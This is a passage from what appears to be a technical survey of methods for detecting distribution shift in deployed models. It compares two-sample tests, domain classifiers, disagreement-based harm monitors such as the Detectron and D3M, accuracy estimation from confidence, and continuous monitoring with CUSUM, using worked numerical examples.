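In *Ensembling Shift Detectors*, Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt (2021) ran a similar comparison on 21 tabular datasets with 5 to 370 columns. They trained a random forest on 1,000 rows of each dataset and simulated ten types of shift, including several forms of biased selection, in which some rows are more likely than others to enter the deployment data. Samples ranged from 10 to 2,000 rows.

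They also built detectors that combine two kinds of evidence. The best one runs KS tests on every column and on the forest's class scores, and raises an alarm if either part finds a change. It first compares 100 random splits of the reference data with one another, then replaces the usual threshold with a significance level at which about 5% of these comparisons would raise an alarm.

The table gives detection rates for seven of the ten types with 1,000 rows:

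| Shift | Class scores | Each column | Domain classifier | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the largest class removed | 23% | 11% | 0% | 34% |
| One small class only | 60% | 55% | 46% | 73% |
| Small Gaussian noise | 74% | 96% | 100% | 99% |
| Adversarial, "ZOO" method | 21% | 43% | 42% | 45% |
| Adversarial, "boundary" method | 72% | 77% | 70% | 98% |
| Rows far from the average mostly dropped | 4% | 20% | 10% | 34% |
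| Only rows near the smallest class kept | 44% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Class scores were the best single signal when class proportions changed. For noise and biased selection, tests on the columns and the domain classifier did much better than class scores, which reverses the order from the image benchmark. A likely reason is that a single column, such as age or income, is more meaningful than a single pixel. The random forests were also trained on only 1,000 rows, and class scores detect shift less well when the model is less accurate. When Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt replaced some of the forests' predictions with random ones, mean accuracy fell from 87% to 52% and the detection of medium noise by class scores fell from 95% to 68%. At an accuracy of 44%, the detection rate was 10%.

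With 1,000 rows, the combined detector was right in 75% of cases across all shifts, compared with 69% for the columns alone, 66% for the domain classifier and 54% for class scores. These figures include one case without a shift for every ten with one, so a detector that never raised an alarm would score 9%. With 10 rows, the combined detector scored 22%, while the three single detectors scored 10% or 11%, which is almost no detection.

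Part of the combined detector's lead comes from its threshold. For datasets with two classes, the adapted significance level for class scores averaged 0.089, whereas the Bonferroni correction would have set it at 0.025. The correction is too strict in this case because the two class scores always sum to one, so the second test repeats the first. Adapted thresholds also improved the single detectors, and an operator can use them without combining detectors.

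The percentages also do not exactly measure the chance that one window raises an alarm, because Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt averaged the p-values of five runs before comparing the result with the significance level. If four runs have p-values of 0.001 and the fifth has 0.40, the average is 0.08. At a significance level of 0.05, that counts as a missed shift, even though four of the five windows would have raised an alarm.

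Thresholds mattered even more when Pullu and colleagues tested detectors on a table of 137.5 million rows from Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer. They gave each row an artificial label and changed the labeling rule partway through the table. The detectors also received the labels, so the test was not label-free. Separate KS tests raised an alarm in every block of rows, whether or not the rule had changed. Pullu and colleagues attribute this to columns that behave like identification numbers, combined with samples taken from the start of each block and of the reference table. Ordinary MMD with a permutation test raised false alarms in 98% of the unchanged blocks.

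A fast approximation to MMD, with a threshold taken from unchanged blocks, had a false alarm rate of 3.2% and detected 80% of the changed blocks when the changes were strong. The false alarm rate is biased downward because some of the blocks used to measure it were also used to set the threshold. When the new rule altered fewer than 0.6% of the labels, no test reliably distinguished changed blocks from unchanged ones. The approximation also used far more rows than ordinary MMD did, so the threshold explains only part of the difference between their results. Even so, a permutation test assumes that unshifted rows are interchangeable, which is not true of blocks of a real table.

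### Single images and windows of aerial photographs

Almansour and Tonguz applied single-input scores and window tests to the same shift, which is the kind of comparison the NeurIPS reviewers had wanted. They trained three networks on one collection and tested them on two others, using only the classes that the collections share. On one of the new collections, UCMerced, the accuracy of the smallest network, ResNet-18, fell from 98.2% to 84.4%. A transformer's accuracy fell about half as much, from 98.8% to 91.5%.

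Six out-of-distribution (OOD) scores separated the original photographs from the shifted ones with an AUROC of only 0.71 to 0.77. At thresholds that accepted 95% of the original photographs, the scores also accepted 83% to 88% of the shifted ones. The Mahalanobis score had the highest AUROC (0.773), but the plain softmax score accepted the fewest shifted photographs.

Window tests on the same network's features did much better. The Cramér–von Mises test worked well with only 16 images, while other tests needed 32 or 64. A test based on the Hellinger distance, another measure of the difference between two distributions, rarely raised an alarm in small windows.

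These detection rates cover only shifted windows, and the paper's main text gives no false alarm rate for unshifted ones. A detector that raised an alarm on every window would have scored 100%. The results therefore do not establish that the Cramér–von Mises test is better than the others, because its implementation may raise alarms more readily whether or not the data has shifted. Before using it, an operator should measure its false alarm rate on a few hundred windows of held-out reference images.

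The advantage of windows over single images is real, however, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose the scores of normal and shifted images both follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of one, and the means differ by d. The AUROC is then

AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

with Φ as in the power formula for classifier tests. The softmax score's AUROC of 0.724 corresponds to d = 0.84. The two distributions overlap heavily, so a single image says little. But the average of n independent scores has a standard error of 1/√n, and the same difference amounts to d√n standard errors. With 64 images, that is 0.84 × 8 = 6.7.

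The next table shows the resulting power at α = 0.05, with a reference average that is known exactly.

| Images in window | Difference in standard errors | Power, all images shifted | Power, a tenth shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 21% | 7% |
| 16 | 3.4 | 96% | 10% |
| 32 | 4.8 | >99% | 13% |
| 64 | 6.7 | >99% | 17% |

The first row roughly matches the experiment, in which the softmax score flagged 17% of the shifted photographs at a false alarm rate of 5%. The last column helps explain why the 2019 detectors did so badly when a tenth of the images changed. The average then moves a tenth as far, so the window must be about a hundred times larger for the same power. A detection rate of 95% requires roughly 1,500 images instead of 15.

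The calculation assumes that the images are independent, so it doesn't apply to overlapping drone photographs. If every pair of scores in a window of 64 has a correlation of just 0.1, the standard deviation of the average is 2.7 times as large, and a test that ignores the correlation would raise false alarms in 27% of windows instead of 5%.

### Medical images

The best evidence for the domain classifier comes from medicine. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, 2024) used 130,486 photographs of the retina to compare a domain classifier, a deep kernel test, and KS tests on the outputs of a network that grades eye damage from diabetes. In most of the shifts tested, the deployment data came from a single subgroup of the original patients or images, so no individual photograph was unusual. All three methods kept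 their false alarm rates close to 5%.

The table gives detection rates after the domain classifier and the deep kernel were trained on 1,000 images from each distribution. The column headings count only the additional images used for the test.

| Deployment data contain only | Method | 10 test images | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with other eye diseases | Domain classifier | 36% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
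| | Deep kernel | 11% | 26% | 40% | 100% |
| Lower-quality images | Domain classifier | 14% | 47% | 81% | 100% |
| | Deep kernel | 8% | 12% | 15% | 42% |
| Women | Domain classifier | 6% | 4% | 8% | 4% |
| | Deep kernel | 8% | 9% | 12% | 18% |

With 30,000 training images and 500 test images, the domain classifier detected a shift to female patients in photographs of the retina 79% of the time. Neither of the other methods detected it reliably. Doctors cannot tell a patient's sex from these photographs, and the domain classifier could not either when it had 1,000 training images.

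Part of the disagreement between this ranking and the 2019 benchmark comes from counting deployment images differently. Rabanser and colleagues counted every deployment image, including the half on which the domain classifier trained. The table above leaves out the classifier's training images, so a window of "100" required 1,100 deployment images. KS tests on the grading network's outputs need no deployment images for training, and they detected the shift to patients with other eye diseases every time with 100 images. An operator who receives 100 images a week would wait one week to run the KS tests and eleven to run the domain classifier.

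The domain classifier's advantage over the deep kernel may come from its network rather than from the type of test. The domain classifier used a ResNet-50, a standard deep network, while the deep kernel used a shallow network on smaller images to save memory. Koch and colleagues showed that image size was not the main reason for the gap. But when they gave the domain classifier a shallow network similar to the deep kernel's, it detected the fall in image quality only 18% of the time with 500 test images, compared with 42% for the deep kernel. They suggest that people know more about how to train ordinary classifiers than kernels. If so, the domain classifier is the more practical choice even though the test is no more powerful.

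Detectors may respond differently to a real event than to simulated subgroups. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) tested them on 239,235 chest X-rays taken at a Canadian hospital group before and after COVID-19 arrived. An MMD test on autoencoder codes combined with classifier outputs detected the first wave after a delay, although the classifier's average AUROC hardly changed.

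Kore and colleagues then changed the mix of patients artificially, with 4,000 images in each sample. A test on classifier outputs alone was nearly as sensitive as one that combined them with autoencoder codes. The combined test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, who made up 6% of patients, but detected an increase in patients over 65, who made up 62%, only when it reached 30%. Koch and colleagues also found that shifts in rarer groups were easier to detect when they compared ethnic groups. But in the X-rays, an increase in inpatients, the largest category, was easier to detect than an increase in outpatients, and Kore and colleagues could not explain why.

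A 40% increase in men was detectable with 4,000 images, but with 500 the p-value never fell below 0.1, whatever the size of the increase. Similarly, Roschewitz and colleagues found that softmax outputs rarely reveal a change in the share of women. A hospital that needs to know the mix of sex or age among its patients would do better to calculate it from its records.

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (2025) compared several representations and tests on clinical records with added noise or swapped columns. The paper's monitor applies MMD to the softmax outputs of a network trained on the records. It uses a rolling 14-day window because patients stayed just under two weeks on average.

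Recent results cast doubt on whether a network's outputs are the best representation for detecting shift in images. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, including blur, contrast and rotation, and ran MMD tests with 200 reference and 200 deployment images. For two networks, the tests raised an alarm in 97% of cases when they used features from the layer before the output, and in 52% when they used five of the network's logits. The false alarm rate was 3% to 7% for both representations. Results were similar for two other networks, with detection rates of 95% for features and 60% for logits.

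The 2019 benchmark could not have revealed this gap because it did not test the classifier's inner features, only representations from pixels, autoencoders and the classifier's outputs. In that benchmark, MMD was much weaker than KS tests on softmax outputs. Badea and colleagues used only MMD, so their finding that features work better than outputs applies to that test. KS tests on the outputs might have narrowed the difference.

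Badea and colleagues also changed the features directly without changing any of the network's outputs. The feature test raised an alarm in all six cases and the logit test in none. In the two further networks, they made small feature changes chosen to add a constant to all five logits. The logit test raised an alarm for the four larger of the six additions, and the feature test for none. Each test can miss shifts that the other detects, so an operator who can run both should do so, dividing α between them.

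Some shifts are so large that the choice of method hardly matters. Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, monitored a tumour classifier on tissue images from two new hospitals, whose scanners differed from those at the reference hospitals. They drew batches of 5,000 images and compared the features using MMD, Wasserstein distance (the average distance that points must move to turn one sample into the other), Mahalanobis distance and a domain classifier. All four measures rose far above their normal levels at both hospitals. MMD rose to about 25 times its usual value, and the domain classifier's AUROC rose from about 0.5, which is chance, to about 1, the maximum. However, the tumour classifier got worse at only one of the two hospitals.

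### Which method for which shift

The table below summarizes these results. The percentages are detection rates from different datasets, so they can be compared within a row but not between rows. "Small" means up to about 200 deployment inputs in total, including any used for training.

| Shift | Small window | Large window | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong noise in images | MMD on autoencoder codes (70% at 100) | The same (100% at 1,000) | Rabanser and colleagues |
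| Medium rotation, displacement and zoom | KS on softmax outputs (67% at 100) | The same (90% at 1,000) | Rabanser and colleagues |
| Blur, contrast and similar changes in X-rays | MMD on network features (97% at 200) | Not tested | Badea and colleagues |
| Fewer images of one class | None reliable | KS on softmax outputs (40% at 1,000, 70% at 10,000) | Rabanser and colleagues |
| Fewer rows of one class in a table | Not reported separately | KS on columns and class scores combined (34% at 1,000) | Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt |
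| Small noise in a table | Not reported separately | Domain classifier (100% at 1,000) or KS on each column (96%) | Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt |
| More patients with other diseases | KS on model outputs (100% at 100) | The same, or a domain classifier | Koch and colleagues |
| Lower image quality within the normal range | None reliable | Domain classifier (81% with 1,000 training and 100 test images) | Koch and colleagues |
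| More women among patients | None reliable | Domain classifier (79% with 30,000 training and 500 test images) | Koch and colleagues |
| New source of aerial photographs | Cramér–von Mises on network features, from 16 images (false alarm rate not given) | Most window tests, from 64 images | Almansour and Tonguz |
| A tenth of images altered | None reliable | KS on softmax outputs (54% at 1,000, 66% at 10,000) | Rabanser and colleagues |

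## Telling harmful shifts from harmless ones

An alarm from a two-sample test means the inputs have probably changed, but the model may still be as accurate as before. Rabanser and colleagues found such a case in COIL-100, which contains photographs of 100 objects from all sides. Their reference data showed the objects at angles from 0 to 175 degrees, and their deployment data from 180 to 355 degrees. The tests detected this shift, and detected none when the researchers shuffled the angles before splitting the photographs. Yet the new angles did not harm the classifier's performance, probably because many objects look similar from opposite sides.

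Let a(x) be the probability that the model is right about input x. If p(y|x) stays the same, so does a(x), and

change in accuracy = Σ_x (q(x) − p(x)) a(x)

Accuracy falls only if the shift increases the share of inputs on which the model is less reliable. Suppose dim images rise from 20% to 60% of the road camera's output. If the classifier is right on 95% of dim images and 95% of the others, its accuracy doesn't change. If it is right on 70% of dim images and 95% of the others, its accuracy falls from 90% to 80%. A test on the inputs gives the same p-value in both cases. Labelled reference data would distinguish the two cases because they include dim images, but they can't show how well the model handles inputs unlike any in the data.

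### Labelling the most foreign inputs

Rabanser and colleagues suggest labeling a few of the most informative inputs after an alarm. The operator takes the deployment inputs that the domain classifier most confidently assigns to the deployment data, has someone label them, and compares these labels with the model's predictions. If the model's error rate is above a threshold the operator chooses, the operator treats the shift as harmful.

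With this method, they judged a medium rotation, displacement and zoom of handwritten digits to be harmful. Approximating the true accuracy well took 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than inputs, or 10 to 100 labels for 10,000 inputs. They acknowledge that having someone available to supply correct labels is a strong assumption. A hospital that waits weeks for a confirmed diagnosis, for example, would wait as long to learn whether a shift is harmful.

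The labelled inputs are also not a random sample. Suppose fog affects 10% of the road camera's images, and the classifier is right for 50% of foggy images and 95% of clear ones. The 40 most foreign images are all foggy, and the classifier gets about 20 of them wrong, but its overall accuracy is still 90.5%. A random sample of 40 images would contain about four mistakes instead of the two expected without fog, too small a difference to notice. Labelling the most foreign inputs therefore helps to find harm, but it doesn't show how much overall accuracy has fallen.

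### The Detectron

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) presents the Detectron, a method that looks for harmful shift without any new labels. It relies on the training data determining how to classify some inputs but not others. If several classifiers do equally well on the training data but disagree on the new inputs, the training data gave little reason to trust any of them on those inputs.

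A model can generalise well beyond its training examples. Ginsberg and colleagues trained a network on digits rotated by 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80 degrees, and its accuracy was nearly the same at every angle they tested from −5 to 85 degrees. A two-sample test could easily detect digits rotated by 30 degrees, but a monitor for harm should ignore them.

The Detectron works as follows:

1. **Train a dissenter.** Copy the deployed classifier f, then train the copy g to predict the correct labels on the training data and to contradict f on the window of new inputs. Stop early if accuracy on held-out validation data falls by more than 5%.
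2. **Repeat on the remainder.** Remove the inputs on which g contradicts f, and train another copy on the rest, up to a total of five.
3. **Compute the disagreement rate,** the share of the window on which at least one copy contradicts f.
4. **Calibrate.** Do the same for 100 random samples of held-out reference inputs, each as large as the window. This step needs no deployment data, so the operator can finish it in advance.
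5. **Compare.** Raise an alarm if the window's disagreement rate exceeds the 95th percentile of the 100 reference rates.

Suppose a window contains 20 road images. The first copy contradicts the deployed classifier on nine of them, the second on three more, the third on one more, and the others on none. The disagreement rate is 13/20 = 65%. If the 95th percentile of the disagreement rate for reference images is 45%, the detector raises an alarm.

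Unlike a domain classifier, the Detectron uses every new input for both training and testing. This reuse does not cause false alarms, because the copies in the calibration runs can overfit just as much.

### The loss and its weight

Let g_c(x) be the probability that the copy assigns to class c, K the number of classes, n the number of training examples and m the number of new inputs. The copy minimises

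L = 1/(n + m) · [ Σ_train −log g_y(x) + λ Σ_new ℓ(x) ]

where the first sum is the ordinary cross-entropy and ℓ is the disagreement loss:

ℓ(x) = −1/(K − 1) Σ_{c ≠ f(x)} log g_c(x)

The disagreement loss is small when the copy spreads its probability over all the classes f did not choose. Suppose the classes are "car", "lorry" and "bicycle", and f labels an image "car". If the copy gives them probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 respectively, the loss is −½(log 0.15 + log 0.05) = 2.45. If it gives them 0.10, 0.50 and 0.40, the loss falls to 0.80, close to the minimum of log 2 = 0.69. Maximising the ordinary cross-entropy for "car" would not work as well, because that quantity has no upper limit and makes training unstable.

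The weight λ should make agreement on the training data the priority. If agreeing on one training example earns a reward of 1 and disagreeing on one new input earns λ, then disagreeing on all m new inputs should earn less than one extra agreement. This requires λm < 1, and Ginsberg and colleagues use

λ = 1/(m + 1)

With 20 new images, λ is 1/21, and contradicting f on all of them scores 20/21 in total. This argument relies on counting agreements, but the actual loss depends on probabilities, so the weight does not strictly guarantee the priority. Stopping training when validation accuracy drops is a further safeguard.

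A large network that trains for too long learns to disagree with f on every input, shifted or not, and the test then has no power. Ginsberg and colleagues advise stopping training when the disagreement rate on reference data is around 50%.

### Detection rates

The Detectron was tested on three shifts that lowered performance. A CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy fell from 87% to 77% on CIFAR-10.1. On Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images, a cancer detector's accuracy fell from 93% to 81% at a new hospital. The AUROC of a model made of decision trees fell from 0.88 to 0.70 on heart disease records from other countries.

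Each cell in the table gives the percentage of 100 random windows that raised an alarm at α = 0.05, for windows of 10, 20 and 50 inputs. The entropy version of the Detectron averages the predictions of f and its copies for each input, measures the entropy of that average, and uses a KS test to compare the results with those from reference data. A deep ensemble is a set of ordinary networks trained from different random starting points.

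| Method | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS, softmax outputs | 7 / 5 / 12 | 16 / 38 / 87 | 13 / 22 / 46 |
| Relative Mahalanobis score | 5 / 3 / 4 | 16 / 40 / 89 | 11 / 36 / 66 |
| Deep ensemble, disagreement | 23 / 40 / 74 | 10 / 11 / 13 | 2 / 0 / 32 |
| Deep ensemble, entropy | 33 / 52 / 68 | 14 / 26 / 82 | 13 / 32 / 64 |
| Domain classifier | 3 / 4 / 4 | 11 / 59 / 59 | 15 / 51 / 98 |
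| Deep kernel | 24 / 10 / 5 | 42 / 62 / 69 | 9 / 12 / 27 |
| H-divergence (compares generative models) | 2 / 5 / 4 | 3 / 7 / 23 | 15 / 26 / 37 |
| Detectron, disagreement | 37 / 54 / 83 | 97 / 100 / 96 | 24 / 57 / 82 |
| Detectron, entropy | 35 / 56 / 92 | 97 / 100 / 100 | 45 / 88 / 100 |

The Detectron's advantage is largest on Camelyon17, where it detected the shift 97% of the time with ten images, compared with 42% for the best other method. On the heart disease records, part of its advantage may come from the type of model, because the Detectron and the domain classifier used decision trees while the other methods used a small neural network.

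These results show that the Detectron is sensitive, but not that it can tell harmful shifts from harmless ones. All three shifts were harmful, so a method that detected every change in the inputs would have scored just as well.

### What disagreement depends on

Whether the copies can disagree with f depends on how flexible they are. Ginsberg and colleagues illustrate this with points in a plane that a quadratic curve separates into two classes. One group of new points lies near the training data and another lies further away. Straight-line classifiers that fit the training data agree on both groups, so the Detectron flags neither, even where a straight line misclassifies points. Quadratic classifiers disagree only on the distant group. More flexible curves disagree on both, and the Detectron would then treat even a small shift as harmful.

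Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that a classifier can minimise the disagreement loss without reaching the greatest possible disagreement. Suppose there are five classes, and a certain kind of input carries three times as much weight in the new data as in the training data. The copy should then contradict f on that input, because the disagreement gained on the new data outweighs the agreement lost on the training data. But the loss divides the new data's weight equally among the four other classes. At the minimum, the copy gives f's class a probability of 1/4 and each of the others 3/16, so it still agrees with f. The problem disappears with two classes. Marchant and colleagues propose a loss without this flaw, and report that it gives the harmful shift test more power.

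### D3M: disagreement without retraining

The Detectron needs the original training data and has to train new classifiers for every window. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, avoid both with a method called D3M. It has three stages:

1. **Train.** Give the network a Bayesian last layer, which outputs a probability distribution over the logits for each input instead of a single set of logits.
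2. **Calibrate.** Take a sample of held-out reference inputs, draw 5,000 alternative sets of predictions for it, and record the highest share of predictions in any set that contradict the network's average prediction. Repeat this for 1,000 samples.
3. **Deploy.** Compute the same maximum for each window, and raise an alarm if it exceeds the 1 − α quantile of the reference values.

The next table gives average detection rates over ten training runs, by window size.

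| Data | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 40% | 45% | 74% | 91% | 99% |
| Camelyon17 | 89% | 93% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Heart disease | 38% | 25% | 69% | 93% | 99% |

These rates look similar to the Detectron's, but D3M's significance level was 0.10, and the Detectron figures the paper lists for comparison are identical to those originally measured at 0.05. Nguyen and colleagues also chose D3M's settings partly for their detection rate on the shifted data, which an operator would not have in advance. They counted only runs with a false alarm rate below 10% on unshifted data. Results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points for 50 heart disease records.

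Unlike the Detectron study, the D3M study included a harmless shift. It trained a model on hospital records to predict whether patients would die within 14 days, then tested it on records from later six-month periods. The model's performance hardly changed, and D3M raised fewer alarms than the other methods. When the study instead trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added patients over 85 to the deployment data, performance fell and all the methods detected the shift. This is direct evidence that a monitor can distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones, although it comes from one dataset.

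D3M's alarms are only loosely related to actual disagreement between classifiers. The software draws the alternative logits independently for each input, so the maximum disagreement depends only on how uncertain the network is about each prediction. D3M therefore resembles a test of whether average confidence has fallen, and would probably miss inputs that the network misclassifies with high confidence.

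The theory also doesn't establish that more disagreement implies lower accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues prove that if there is no concept shift and the true labelling rule is among the classifiers considered, a fall in accuracy implies that some good alternative classifier disagrees with the model more often on the new inputs. Their proof of the converse requires the disagreement rate to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is the model's error rate and κ is at least the total variation distance between the two distributions of inputs. But no disagreement rate can change by more than that distance, so a real shift never meets this condition. More disagreement means that the training data support the model's predictions less firmly, but those predictions may still be right.

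A test that detects harmful shift by measuring how often alternative classifiers disagree with the model can provably fail at any window size. The test has little power if good alternative classifiers disagree with the model as much on reference data as on the new inputs. This is more likely when the model is inaccurate. If a model is wrong for 20% of inputs, an equally good classifier can disagree with it on up to 40% of the reference data, so a disagreement rate of 35% on new inputs would look normal.

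### CALD: disagreement for tabular foundation models

Some recent models for tables, such as TabPFN, read a whole labelled dataset as part of their input and predict new rows without further training, so the Detectron has no separate training run to imitate. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) adapted the Detectron's idea to such models in a method called CALD.

CALD sets aside some labelled reference rows, called the anchor. It briefly trains the model's last part to stay correct on the anchor while contradicting its own predictions for the window, then measures the loss on the anchor. These aims conflict when the window resembles the reference data, which keeps the anchor loss high. If the window has shifted, the model can change its predictions there with little increase in the anchor loss, so CALD raises an alarm when that loss is unusually low. With k calibration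 rounds, the false alarm rate is at most α + 1/(k + 1), or 6% for α = 0.05 and 99 rounds.

Across 14 datasets, CALD matched or beat 15 other detectors on harmful shifts and gave the best trade-off on harmless ones. However, the researchers used data with known shifts to choose the learning rate for their main comparison, so the false alarm guarantee does not apply to those results. Their proof that shifts lower the anchor loss applies only to very large shifts, and the condition it requires did not hold on any of the ten datasets where they checked it. Even so, the two aims conflicted less under shift on nine of those ten datasets, as the explanation predicts.

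### Estimating accuracy from confidence

An operator might prefer an estimate of the accuracy itself. Garg and colleagues, who proved that unlabelled data determine accuracy only under a further assumption, also proposed a simple estimator called average thresholded confidence (ATC). It has two steps:

1. On labelled reference data, find the threshold t at which the share of inputs with confidence below t equals the model's error rate.
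2. In deployment, take the share of inputs with confidence below t as the estimated error rate.

Suppose the road camera's classifier is right for 900 of 1,000 reference images, and 100 of the 1,000 have a confidence below 0.62. The threshold is then 0.62, because the number of images below it equals the number of errors. The images below it need not be the ones the classifier gets wrong. If 25% of the images in a later window fall below the threshold, the estimated accuracy is 75%.

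ATC assumes that after the shift, the number of examples below the reference confidence threshold still equals the number of errors. Garg and colleagues note that some threshold would always give the right accuracy estimate in deployment, but finding it would take labels. Their evidence that the reference threshold still works is empirical, since it gave accurate estimates for modern networks in a wide range of settings.

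A new type of vehicle can violate the assumption. Suppose 20% of traffic is now a new van that the classifier wrongly labels "lorry" with a confidence of 0.97, and the other 80% is unchanged. Only 8% of images fall below the threshold, so ATC's accuracy estimate rises from 90% to 92%, while true accuracy falls from 90% to 72%. Fog can make ATC underestimate accuracy if it lowers the classifier's confidence but not its accuracy.

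As with the regression from rotation accuracy, an operator can turn ATC's estimate into a test by checking whether it is unusually low for a window compared with estimates for reference samples. Ginsberg and colleagues consider ATC, used this way, conceptually identical to black box shift detection. They did test the projection norm, which trains a network on the model's predictions for the new inputs and measures how far its weights are from those of a reference network. On CIFAR-10.1, the projection norm detected the shift in 39% of windows of 50 images, compared with 92% for the Detectron. It needed about 500 images to reach 99%.

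*Suitability Filter* (2025) combines several signals to test whether accuracy has fallen by more than a margin the operator sets. In experiments on satellite images, it detected every fall of more than 3%. Its guarantee against false alarms holds only if its estimates meet a condition, which the paper relaxes by adjusting the margin.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Another way to estimate the error rate is to train several networks that differ only in their random starting points and measure how often two of them disagree. This rate equals their average error rate if the share of networks voting for a class matches how often that class is correct. Suppose 80% of the networks call a set of images "car" and 20% call them "lorry". Two networks chosen at random disagree on such an image with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. If 80% of these images really show cars and the rest show lorries,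 a random network is wrong with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, which is also 0.32.

This assumes that the networks' votes are calibrated, so that the share of votes for a class matches how often that class is correct. If only 60% of the images show cars, the error rate is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44, but the disagreement is still 0.32. In the worst case, all the networks make the same mistake and never disagree.

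Something like this seems to have happened on Camelyon17. The error rate rose from 7% to 19% at the new hospital, yet a test on the ensemble's disagreement detected the shift in only 13% of windows of 50 images. If disagreement had also risen from 7% to 19%, the test would have detected the shift in about 76% of windows. The Detectron did much better because it trains its classifiers to disagree, instead of relying on chance differences between them.

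### Should a monitor ignore harmless shifts?

*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) argues that monitors should look for deterioration rather than shift, because tests on the inputs don't measure the model's performance and can lead to needless retraining. Other methods share this goal but define harm differently. *WATCH* (2025) treats a shift as harmless if the model's prediction sets (lists of plausible labels) still contain the true label as often as promised. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) tracks estimated errors over time instead of true errors.

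The opposite view is that every shift should trigger an alarm, because nobody can rule out harm without labels. Rabanser and colleagues note that a shift can in theory lower performance by any amount, but that in practice distributions shift constantly and often harmlessly.

The choice between a two-sample test and a harm monitor depends largely on how much work an investigation takes compared with how much harm a missed failure does. Suppose that of 100 windows, 60 have shifted harmlessly and five harmfully. A sensitive two-sample test that detects 95% of both kinds raises 57 alarms for harmless shifts and finds 4.75 harmful ones on average. A harm monitor that flags 10% of the harmless shifts and 75% of the harmful ones raises six alarms for harmless shifts and finds 3.75 harmful ones. The two-sample test thus finds one more harmful shift but raises 51 more alarms for harmless ones. If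 each alarm leads someone to label 40 inputs, finding the extra harmful shift takes about 2,000 more labels. That much labeling may be worthwhile for a model that reads cancer scans but not for one that sorts holiday photographs.

In practice, an operator would not know the 75%. A harm monitor's detection rate depends on whether its assumption holds for the next shift, and when the model misreads a van with high confidence, the monitor raises no alarm, so the operator does not see that the monitor has failed. This is a reason to use harm monitors to decide which alarms to investigate first, rather than to dismiss the others.

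A monitor that raises an alarm on every input shift can still miss harmful shifts, because pure concept shift leaves the inputs unchanged. A small random sample of labels can reveal a loss of accuracy from any type of shift. With 100 labels, a test at α = 0.05 detects a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80% about 87% of the time. Label-free monitors are most useful where labels are expensive or arrive weeks after the predictions.

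## Monitoring continuously while limiting false alarms

A deployed model needs checking every day, but the tests described so far limit the false alarm rate for a single window. If nothing shifts and an operator tests 30 independent days of data at α = 0.05, the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95³⁰ = 0.79

False alarms also accumulate when an operator keeps adding data to one sample and rechecking it. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) reports a simulation of an ordinary confidence bound with a permitted error rate of 10%. The bound kept to that rate when it was checked once, but when it was recomputed as data arrived, the share of runs in which it had failed at least once soon passed 10%.

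With a Bonferroni correction for 30 daily tests, each test uses a significance level of 0.05/30 = 0.0017. In the road camera example, where 20% of reference images are dim, a window of 100 must then contain at least 33 dim images, rather than 28, to raise an alarm. If the share of dim images rises to 25%, the chance that one window detects the change drops from 28% to less than 5%. A monitor with no end date needs significance levels that keep shrinking, such as 6α/(π²i²) on day i, which is 0.00003 by day 30 for α = 0.05. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that such corrections give much looser bounds than methods designed for continuous monitoring, because they don't account for how much data successive tests share.

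### Window length and dependent inputs

A short window fills quickly but contains little evidence. The table compares two windows for the road camera, with thresholds that give each about one false alarm per 30,000 images. The delays are averages for a shift that begins at the start of a window.

| Window | Dim images needed | Delay if share rises to 25% | Delay if share rises to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
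| 100 images | 32 | 1,400 images | 100 images |
| 1,000 images | 224 | 1,000 images | 1,000 images |

The short window detects the large shift ten times faster but the small one more slowly. An operator who doesn't know which size of shift to expect can't choose the best window length in advance.

These figures assume independent images, but successive frames from a road camera are not independent. If a monitor counts lorries and each vehicle stays in view for ten frames, a window of 1,000 frames contains only 100 vehicles, and a test at α = 0.05 would raise a false alarm in about 30% of windows. Keeping one frame per vehicle solves this problem.

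Slower patterns are harder to remove. *Context-Aware Drift Detection* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) describes an app that different age groups use at different times of the week, a search engine that gets a surge of similar queries after a news story, and food orders that change with the weather. Thinning the data does not help, because a whole day's inputs share the same weather.

### CUSUM

The classical way to avoid choosing a window is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which Page introduced in 1954. It adds up the evidence for a shift and resets the total to zero whenever it becomes negative:

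S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + log(q(x_t)/p(x_t)))

Here p is the distribution before the shift and q is the one the operator wants to detect. If the operator designs the camera's detector for a rise from 20% to 25%, each dim image adds log(0.25/0.20) = 0.223 and every other image subtracts 0.065. Before a shift, the total tends to fall back to zero, so a long normal period cannot offset the evidence of a later shift.

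With a threshold of about 5.3, this detector also raises roughly one false alarm per 30,000 images. On average, it detects a rise to 25% after about 600 images and a rise to 60% after about 50, faster than either window in both cases.

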